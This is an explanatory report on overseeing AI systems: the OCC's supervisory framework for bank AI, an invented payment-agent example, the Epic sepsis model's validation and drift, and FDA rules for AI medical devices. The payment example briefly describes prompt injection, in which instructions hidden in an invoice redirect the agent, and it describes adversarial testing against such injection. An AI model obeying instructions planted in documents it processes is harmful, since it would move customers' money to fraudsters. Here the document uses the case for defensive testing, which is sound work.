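The framework sets no expectations for banks. The OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, and none of it is enforceable, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It may carry more weight in practice because, as Schroeder points out, banks typically follow such guidance closely.

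The OCC arranged sixteen components under six pillars. The table lists each component once, but two also belong to a second pillar: human controls to oversight, and cybersecurity to resilience.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | The consequences of an unsuitable output or action | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
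| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Approval or supervision by people; cybersecurity; privacy; compliance; data governance; management of model risk |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure | Operational resilience |
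| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, regardless of how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists other factors, including whether anyone can reverse the action and which systems the agent is allowed to use.

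Morrison Foerster reports that performance monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Suppose an agent makes 20,000 payments a month and gets 100 of them wrong, at about $200 each. One more wrong payment, of $500,000, would involve 25 times as much money as the other hundred together, but a bank that tracked only the average error rate would miss it, because the rate would rise only from 0.500% to 0.505%.

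The OCC left each bank to set thresholds that suit the system's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Banks may also vary the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing according to how important the use is. This flexibility makes sense because banks use AI for everything from meeting notes to credit decisions, but two banks could test the same agent very differently, and an examiner would have no minimum to compare them with. The components on purpose and risk suggest another review after any "material change", which a bank would have to define for a model that its supplier updates often.

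Independent challenge and internal audit share a component in the pillar on evidence that controls keep working. The OCC adds that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. The 2011 guidance was more specific and called for challengers who had no stake in the result and could get a model changed. Such people can still usefully test a rented language model, even if the supplier won't show them how it was built. They can write their own test cases and keep them from the team that configures the system, so that the team can't tune it to pass. But they probably can't get the model itself changed, so they need influence over the bank's decisions about what the system may do and whether to use it at all.

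### An illustration: an agent that can start payments

The bank in this example is invented, and its numbers and thresholds do not come from the OCC. The bank offers small businesses an AI agent that pays their suppliers. The agent reads an invoice, compares it with the order and starts the payment. It handles 20,000 payments a month, or about 1,000 each working day.

The bank first documents what the agent may do. The agent may pay invoices that match an order, from one account per customer. It may not change a supplier's bank details. The payment system enforces these limits because a language model sometimes fails to follow written instructions, and a fraudster can hide new ones in the text of an invoice, an attack called prompt injection.

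For every payment, the bank logs the invoice, the data the agent looked up, each tool it used, the model version, the amount, the recipient and any human approval. Staff need the model version to tell whether a rise in errors began with an update, and the intermediate steps to tell whether the agent made a wrong payment because it misread the invoice or because it followed a fraudster's instructions.

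The agent starts in shadow mode, and the bank compares its proposals with the payments that staff make. These are an imperfect benchmark because staff also make mistakes. Shadow mode won't include many attacks, so testers also create 3,000 invoices with hidden instructions and run them against dummy accounts. If none succeeds, the bank can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.1% (a rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of trials). That still allows up to about one success per thousand attempts, and it applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers thought of. The bank repeats both sets of tests when the model or its instructions change.

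**Sampling.** The OCC's framework includes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. Approving all 20,000 payments at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for more than six people. The bank therefore requires a person to approve only the 1,000 riskiest payments, which are large or go to suppliers with new bank details. Staff check a random sample of 400 of the other 19,000 afterwards.

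Suppose they find 15 wrong payments among the 1,000 and 2 among the 400. The second rate is 0.5%, which gives an estimated 95 wrong payments among the 19,000 and about 110 in total, or 0.55%. Pooling the two groups would wrongly give 1.2% (17 errors in 1,400 checks), more than double that estimate. The 0.55% is still rough, because with only two errors in the sample of 400, the number among the 19,000 could plausibly be anything from about a dozen to 340.

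Random checks are also unlikely to catch rare but serious errors. If one of the 19,000 payments went to a fraudster, a sample of 400 would have a 2% chance of including it. To find such errors, the bank has to rely on automatic rules that check every payment, and on complaints. Complaints are biased, because a supplier who was paid twice is less likely to call the bank than one who wasn't paid.

The people who approve payments also need testing, because they may come to trust the agent too much. The bank mixes 50 deliberately wrong payments into their queue, with safeguards so that no money moves. If they catch 40, their sensitivity is 80%, so they probably approved about four real errors in addition to the 15 they caught.

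The bank suspends the agent immediately after one confirmed payment to a fraudster. It needs a threshold for ordinary errors. Staff review about 50 payments a day before they go out and normally reject fewer than one. If the bank suspends the agent whenever staff reject four or more in a day, chance alone will trigger the rule once or twice a year. If a fault makes errors five times as common, the rule has about an even chance of triggering each day, so the bank will usually catch the fault within a day or two.

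The bank also rehearses cutting off the agent's access. If this takes 15 minutes during business hours, about 30 more payments will go out, and the bank may be unable to recover some of them. Staff then have to pay the remaining invoices by hand, which they can do only if enough of them still know how.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that AI agents require more than a human in the loop, and identifies three ways to oversee them: auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering. The bank's random checks are an audit, and its daily count of rejections is a simple form of monitoring. The bank has no way to steer the agent, because staff can reject a payment or shut the agent down but can't correct it halfway through a task.

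### Whether the exclusion left a gap

Supporters of the exclusion point to the speed of change. Detailed rules written in April might well have required banks to run tests that were out of date by November. American Banker's piece on regulatory silence, which quoted the exclusion, argues that no fixed framework could keep pace with the technology, and that banks' existing duties still apply in the meantime. Auditors will still trace the data, so a bank that reads the exclusion as permission to do nothing has misunderstood it. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) takes a related view, arguing that although the federal guidance stopped short of rules, examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses (Campbell, *Bowman*,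 2026).

Critics reply that banks now have to work out the hardest cases themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this point especially about AI agents. It also cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The lawsuit figure is weak evidence about banks because it isn't limited to them, and almost any count that starts in 2021, before most people had used generative AI, will show enormous growth.

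State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, took the dispute to Congress in September. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from federal agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports the argument that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI risks.

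The OCC's framework came after these complaints and partly addresses them. It gives examiners of national banks a list of things to look at, which banks can also read. But the Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not issue it, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to measure themselves against it. A proposal on the risks of relying on outside suppliers may address more of the complaints, and it matters to any bank that rents its language model. In November four federal agencies gave the public more time to comment on the proposal (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

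The speed of change is a good reason not to fix metrics or thresholds, but a weaker one for excluding generative AI altogether. The 2011 guidance set few numbers and lasted 15 years, during which banks' models changed a great deal. A duty to log an agent's actions, limit its permissions and rehearse its shutdown would still apply when the next model arrived. The exclusion is also based on technology, whereas the OCC's own framework recommends looking at consequences. By that standard, the case for regularly testing a payment agent is stronger than for many of the scorecards that remain in scope.

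The critics' strongest point may be that an examiner who finds a problem could struggle to make the bank fix it. Suppose an examiner learns that a bank has never tested whether it can stop its payment agent. The framework gives the examiner a reason to ask about this, but the bank has not broken any requirement in it. To demand a change, the examiner would have to show that the omission was an unsafe or unsound practice or violated some other rule, which is harder to do before any money has gone missing.

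## A sepsis alarm in US hospitals: errors found after launch

The worry about untested payment agents is still mostly hypothetical, but a similar problem has already occurred in US hospitals. Hundreds installed an AI sepsis alarm before anyone outside the company that built it had tested it adequately.

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs start to fail. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, resemble those of many other illnesses.

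In 2018 Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of the patient-record software it sells to many US hospitals. The first version was a logistic regression, like the credit scorecards, developed on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Every 15 minutes it used the latest data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Staff received an alert if the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8. The Food and Drug Administration did not clear any continuous AI sepsis monitor until May 2026, when Bayesian Health, a rival company, announced the first clearance in Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*.

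### What the Michigan validation found

In June 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues). They took the model's scores for 27,697 adults across 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and checked which patients had developed sepsis. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

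With a threshold of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the cases (33% sensitivity) and produced about seven false alarms for every true one (12% precision). It flagged 18% of all stays, and flagging the same number at random would have caught 18% of the cases.

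Even the 843 correct alerts overstate the benefit, because doctors gave all but 183 of those patients timely antibiotics anyway. The hospital would have had to investigate about 38 flagged stays to find one patient for whom the alert might have made a difference.

The area under the curve (AUC) was only 0.63. The curve plots the model's sensitivity against the share of patients without sepsis whom it wrongly flags, at each threshold from 100 down to 0. At a threshold of 6, those figures are 33% and 17%. At 0 the model flags everyone, so both are 100%. A perfect score would have an AUC of 1, while a score unrelated to sepsis would flag patients with and without sepsis at the same rate, giving a diagonal line and an AUC of 0.5.

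Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 for 922,754 patients or stays, so the weaker performance was not confined to Michigan. Results varied greatly between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which is where a good alarm would be most useful.

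Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes alone. A Michigan researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but considered this definition too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

### Epic's reply and the second version

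Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It told Jercich that the researchers' threshold was low, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

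The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed more. Raising the threshold could not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range. The argument about tuning is stronger, because the model improved once Epic let hospitals train it on their own patients' data.

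Epic had begun work on a second version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version, released in 2022, replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small sets of yes-or-no rules, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. In research, patients usually meet Sepsis-3 if their records show a laboratory culture and antibiotics, which indicate that doctors suspected an infection, and a clear decline in organ function at about the same time.

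Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version performed better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers chose a threshold for each that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

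| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

For the last row, the researchers recalculated the results without patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if no blood count is available yet. This is a fair way to assess the model, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis cases the alarm will catch should include these patients.

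The thresholds also differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. Staff would still have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second version in shadow mode at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, from March to August 2024 (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care, and 0.85 under the CDC's. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, with a precision of 11%. They found no drift in the weekly AUC.

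This 0.89 is not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021 because the patients were different. The 2021 Michigan study covered only patients admitted to hospital, whereas about two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis, and such patients are easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department at Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.75. The side-by-side test at four health systems is better evidence that the new version is an improvement, probably a large one.

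By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one. In a statement to Vaidya, a healthcare journalist, Epic cited the four-site test and said its advice to customers was consistent with the finding that such models benefit from local validation. Small hospitals will find local validation hard because they have few cases. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months. With about 50 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

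### The COVID-19 surge

In April 2020, before Michigan's researchers had published anything about the alarm, nurses at the hospital reported too many sepsis alerts, and the committee that oversees its clinical AI switched the alarm off. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses were right. They counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

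The cause was data drift and probably also concept drift. The inputs changed because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. But the number of alerts also rose, and cancelling operations can't create new alerts, so sicker patients must also have arrived.

The case for concept drift comes from *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter whose co-authors include the head of Michigan's AI committee. The letter says the pandemic fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was often a sign of a bacterial infection. In April 2020 it could easily mean COVID-19, so the same temperature pointed to bacterial sepsis less often. This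 makes sense, but the letter gives no figures. Evidence of concept drift would have to show that patients with the same score had sepsis less often than before, and the study of 24 hospitals can't show this because it didn't measure accuracy.

The hospital didn't need to settle the question before it acted, because nurses were short of time and even correct alerts might have led them to follow procedures written for bacterial sepsis. The alarm later came back into use at Michigan and ran until the second version replaced it in November 2024.

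### Catching a change with a running total

A hospital can also watch for such changes automatically. One method is the cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM), which keeps a running total of how far the readings are above normal:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t reaches h

Here S_t is today's total and S_{t−1} is yesterday's. The reading z_t could be the share of patients with an alert today, measured in standard deviations above the usual average. A standard deviation is the typical size of the day-to-day variation. Each day the chart adds the new reading and subtracts an allowance, k, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The total never goes below zero, because otherwise a run of quiet days could hide a later rise.

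If k is 0.5, h is 4 and every reading is one standard deviation above normal, the total grows by 0.5 a day and reaches 4 on the eighth day. No single reading would attract attention, since chance produces one at least that high about one day in six. The population stability index that banks use compares two snapshots, so it can't build up evidence from day to day.

A lower h gives a faster alarm but more false ones. These are approximate averages for k = 0.5:

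| h | Days to detect a rise of one standard deviation | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 120 |
| 4 | 8 | 340 |
| 5 | 10 | 930 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 delays detection by two days and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. That may be a good trade-off for a hospital with many models. If it ran 20 independent charts with h at 4, it would have a false alarm about every 17 days, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

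The averages also assume that each day's reading is independent of the one before. Patients usually stay for several days, so high readings come in runs, and false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows. Control charts like this one come from manufacturing, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* warns that factory data are much more uniform than hospital data.

The weekly figures from the 24 hospitals show how the CUSUM chart might have performed in 2020. With the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case as the baseline, the chart's total would have been 0.3 in the week of the first case, 3.4 a week later and 17 the week after that. The alarm would have come about three weeks after the first case, hardly sooner than Michigan acted on the nurses' complaints. A simple rule that triggers at three standard deviations would have detected the change a week earlier.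 CUSUM charts are most useful for small changes that persist, which nurses are less likely to notice.

To find out whether the alerts are correct, the hospital has to compare them with what happened to the patients, because a chart of alerts can't show this. But the alarm itself may have changed those outcomes.

### How a useful alarm spoils its own test

A hypothetical alarm for septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 would go into shock, and so would 10 of the other 900. The alarm's true precision is 40%, and its sensitivity is 80% (40 of 50).

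Doctors treat all the flagged patients and prevent half of the cases of shock among them. The records now show 20 cases among the flagged patients and 10 among the others, so precision appears to be 20% and sensitivity 67%. If the treatment had worked every time, precision and sensitivity would both appear to be zero. Treatment may also have lowered the measured accuracy of CHARTwatch in Toronto, on a smaller scale.

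Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a "victim of its own success" and warn that doctors may lose trust in it. A hospital might also retrain it on the misleading outcomes, or switch it off. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy stayed constant while the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity was then off by about 40% of its true value, and measured precision by about 65%.

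An alarm's alerts can also inflate its measured accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if doctors order a culture and antibiotics. If the model flags someone whose kidneys are failing for another reason, and the doctor orders both as a precaution, the patient may now meet the definition of sepsis and the false alarm counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, because the alarm was live at all four sites. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, but this is only partly reassuring because the old version had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals. The shadow-mode test at Mass General Brigham is better evidence because no doctor saw the scores. Its AUC of 0.89 is within the range from the four live sites.

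Predictions of death can be even more self-confirming. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital therefore doesn't offer them a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and the patients die. A model retrained on those deaths predicts a 0% chance.

### A score that reads the doctor's orders

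The first version of Epic's model had a different fault. It used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a score that rises after the order gives little warning.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the same model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

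| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors were acting on it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of action included orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Precision in the bottom row is about the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so alerts before doctors acted were no better than picking patients at random.

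An AUC below 0.5 would normally mean that the score was slightly worse than guessing, but the study's method may partly explain the result. The researchers used each patient's highest score in the permitted period. Patients who neither had sepsis nor were treated for it could collect scores throughout their stay, while many sepsis patients had only a few hours, so the patients without sepsis had more chances of a high score. Even so, the AUC was far below what Epic had reported. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published findings of positive effects on patients.

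The second version does much better on this test. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition when they excluded predictions made after the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate test.

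### What it costs to find the true error rate

Every hospital with such an alarm could evaluate only the predictions made before treatment, since this requires no change in patient care. But this corrects only for the error that arises when the alarm's risk scores use doctors' orders as an input. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, it still counts as a false alarm.

The event the hospital measures from also matters. At Mass General Brigham, with a threshold of 9, the typical warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met that definition. These cases were not the ones at Mass General Brigham, but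 an alert could easily come before a patient meets the definition and still be too late to help the doctor.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many patients would have had the bad outcome without the alarm. Their formula for precision is

true precision = observed precision − (effect of the alarm on the outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the septic shock example, the alarm lowered the rate of shock from 50 to 30 in 1,000, an effect of −0.02, and flagged 10% of patients. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10, or 40%, which is correct. In practice the hospital can't observe the −0.02 and has to estimate it from how many more patients now receive treatment and how well the treatment works. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look useless. The researchers can adjust for differences in the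 records, but nobody can test whether they have included everything that matters.

This method puts no patient at risk, but Ansari and colleagues have tested it only in simulations. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet work for a score that changes every 15 minutes. A CUSUM chart of errors doesn't solve the problem either. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which one such chart, designed to allow for treatment, became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more.

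The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts from some flagged patients, chosen at random, and see what happens to them. A bank does something similar when it approves a few applicants below its cut-off, but it risks mainly its own money. To measure a precision of 13% to within 3 percentage points, a hospital would have to withhold alerts from about 480 flagged patients, of whom about 60 would have sepsis. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which pooled 18 studies, links alert systems to a 19% lower risk of death. If the alerts caused all of that reduction, and it lowered the death rate among the 60 patients with sepsis from 16% to 13%, withholding alerts for one measurement would cause about two more deaths.

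That estimate could be much too high, because hospitals that install alerts often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model itself had improved outcomes, and they considered that study highly prone to bias. Withholding an alarm is easier to justify while nobody knows whether it helps. Balcarcel and colleagues favour trials that randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use a model or not, though they concede that such trials are slow and expensive and that the model may be out of date by the end.

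Such a trial is easiest to justify before staff depend on the alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of Epic's model silently at the same time, but the four health systems were already relying on the alerts to care for patients.

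## AI medical devices after FDA clearance

Epic's sepsis alarm reached hundreds of hospitals without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most commercial AI that reads medical images does go through the agency, usually by the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that 1,357 AI devices had been cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, more than three-quarters of them in radiology. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found registered trials for only 0.3% of the radiology tools, or about three products. For nearly all the others, ordinary hospital use is the first test on a large number of patients.

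### What the maker has to do

A maker must keep a file of complaints and decide whether each one needs investigating. If it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it has 30 days to tell the FDA. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report such a death to the FDA and the maker, or such an injury to the maker. They don't have to report malfunctions.

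A recall is any correction or removal of a product that violates FDA rules, often because the product could harm someone. A software recall usually means an update or a warning to users, and the device may stay in use throughout. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. The FDA then sorts them into three classes, from Class I (a reasonable chance of serious harm or death) to Class III (harm is unlikely).

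All of these duties begin when somebody notices a problem. The FDA can order a follow-up study for some higher-risk devices or attach conditions to an approval, but it has no general rule requiring makers to keep measuring the accuracy of cleared AI devices.

### Updates agreed in advance

A maker normally needs a new clearance to change a cleared device significantly, which discourages frequent retraining. To avoid this, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, stating which updates it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The FDA finalised its guidance on the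 plans in December 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, and reissued it in August 2025.

A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. Take an invented product that checks adults' chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. Its plan might allow these changes:

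| Change | Limits | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer X-rays | Same inputs, same output, same type of network | Sensitivity no more than 2 percentage points below the cleared version, and false alarms no more than 2 points above it |
| Support for another manufacturer's scanner | Adults, standard frontal views | The same, on X-rays from that scanner |
| A different alert threshold | Between 0.40 and 0.60 | The same |

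Reading children's X-rays or looking for a second disease would need a new application.

Suppose the maker retrains the model, and both versions read the same 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs. The new version catches 12 cases that the old one missed and misses 8 that the old one caught. The gain is 4 cases, or 1 percentage point. With b and c for the two counts and n for the number of X-rays, the standard error of that gain is

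√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

or about 1.1 points. The 95% range for the true change is therefore −1.2 to +3.2 points. Its lower end is above −2, so the sensitivity test is passed. If each version had read a different set of 400 X-rays, the range would have been roughly −2.7 to +4.7, and the same update would have failed.

Even with the paired test, a new version exactly as good as the old one would pass only about 43% of the time at this sample size, because chance often pushes the lower end of the range below −2. Raising the pass rate to 90% would take about 1,300 X-rays of collapsed lungs. If one X-ray in a hundred shows a collapsed lung, the maker would have to search about 130,000 X-rays to find that many.

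Comparing every update with the version the FDA cleared prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. With 1,300 X-rays, an update that lowers true sensitivity by half a point would still pass about two times in three. If the plan compared each version with the one before, six such updates could lower it by 3 points without any of them failing. The maker also needs to replace some of the test X-rays from time to time, because developers who repeatedly see results from the same set will gradually tune the model to it.

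The plan should also cover what happens after release. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its summary of the FDA's advice on adaptive generative features, mentions notifying users and monitoring performance across institutions and patient groups. The maker of the collapsed-lung software could release the update to two hospitals first and go back to the old version if the share of X-rays flagged moves outside a set range.

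A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer makes, but not changes at the hospital, such as new scanners or sicker patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but drift without a design change does not.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a *JAMA Health Forum* study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6%) had been recalled, a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

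The early recalls could mean that many devices had faults at launch that a proper trial would have exposed. The researchers lean towards this explanation, noting that 510(k) clearance doesn't require prospective testing on people, so many devices reach the market with little or no clinical evaluation. But many devices in the sample were also new. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* describes a tenfold increase in authorised AI devices since 2018. A device cleared in early 2024 could not yet have been recalled in its third year, which raises the share of early recalls. Faults are also far more likely to be found in a product used in a thousand hospitals than in one used in ten. A fair test of the link between validation and recalls would compare validated and unvalidated devices of the same type, age and number of users.

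The fact that the other 890 devices have not been recalled does not show that they work, because a recall happens only after someone finds a fault.

Adverse-event reports should help show how AI devices perform after clearance, and the FDA publishes them in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined its reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. They found 943, of which more than 98% concerned fewer than five products. Hospitals and makers probably didn't recognise many problems with the several hundred other devices as reportable, or didn't connect them with the AI.

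The form is part of the reason. It records what happened, on what date, to which patient and with which device. This works well when a pump stops, but Babic and colleagues argue that the form has no proper place for the ways AI typically deteriorates, such as data drift and concept drift.

The collapsed-lung software, for example, could miss twice as many cases without causing any event that anyone is obliged to report. Suppose a hospital sees 200 collapsed lungs a year and the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Missed cases rise from 20 a year to 40, which is less than one extra every two weeks. A radiologist still reads each of those X-rays, only later, so most of the patients come to no lasting harm. Each miss also looks like the ones expected from a device with 90% sensitivity.

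### Detecting drift in images

If errors go unreported, a hospital can monitor the device's inputs. Banks do this with the stability index, but an X-ray has millions of pixels and no score bands, so the software first has to reduce each image to a short list of numbers.

The experiment people usually cite, in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), compared three ways of detecting the change between chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. The first used images compressed by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The second, called black box shift detection, used a diagnostic model's predicted probabilities for each disease. The third combined the two. None of these methods needs correct diagnoses, so none has to wait for them.

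A statistical test then has to decide whether the old and new lists of numbers differ by more than chance. A standard choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each pair of images:

MMD² = (average similarity within the old images) + (average similarity within the new images) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

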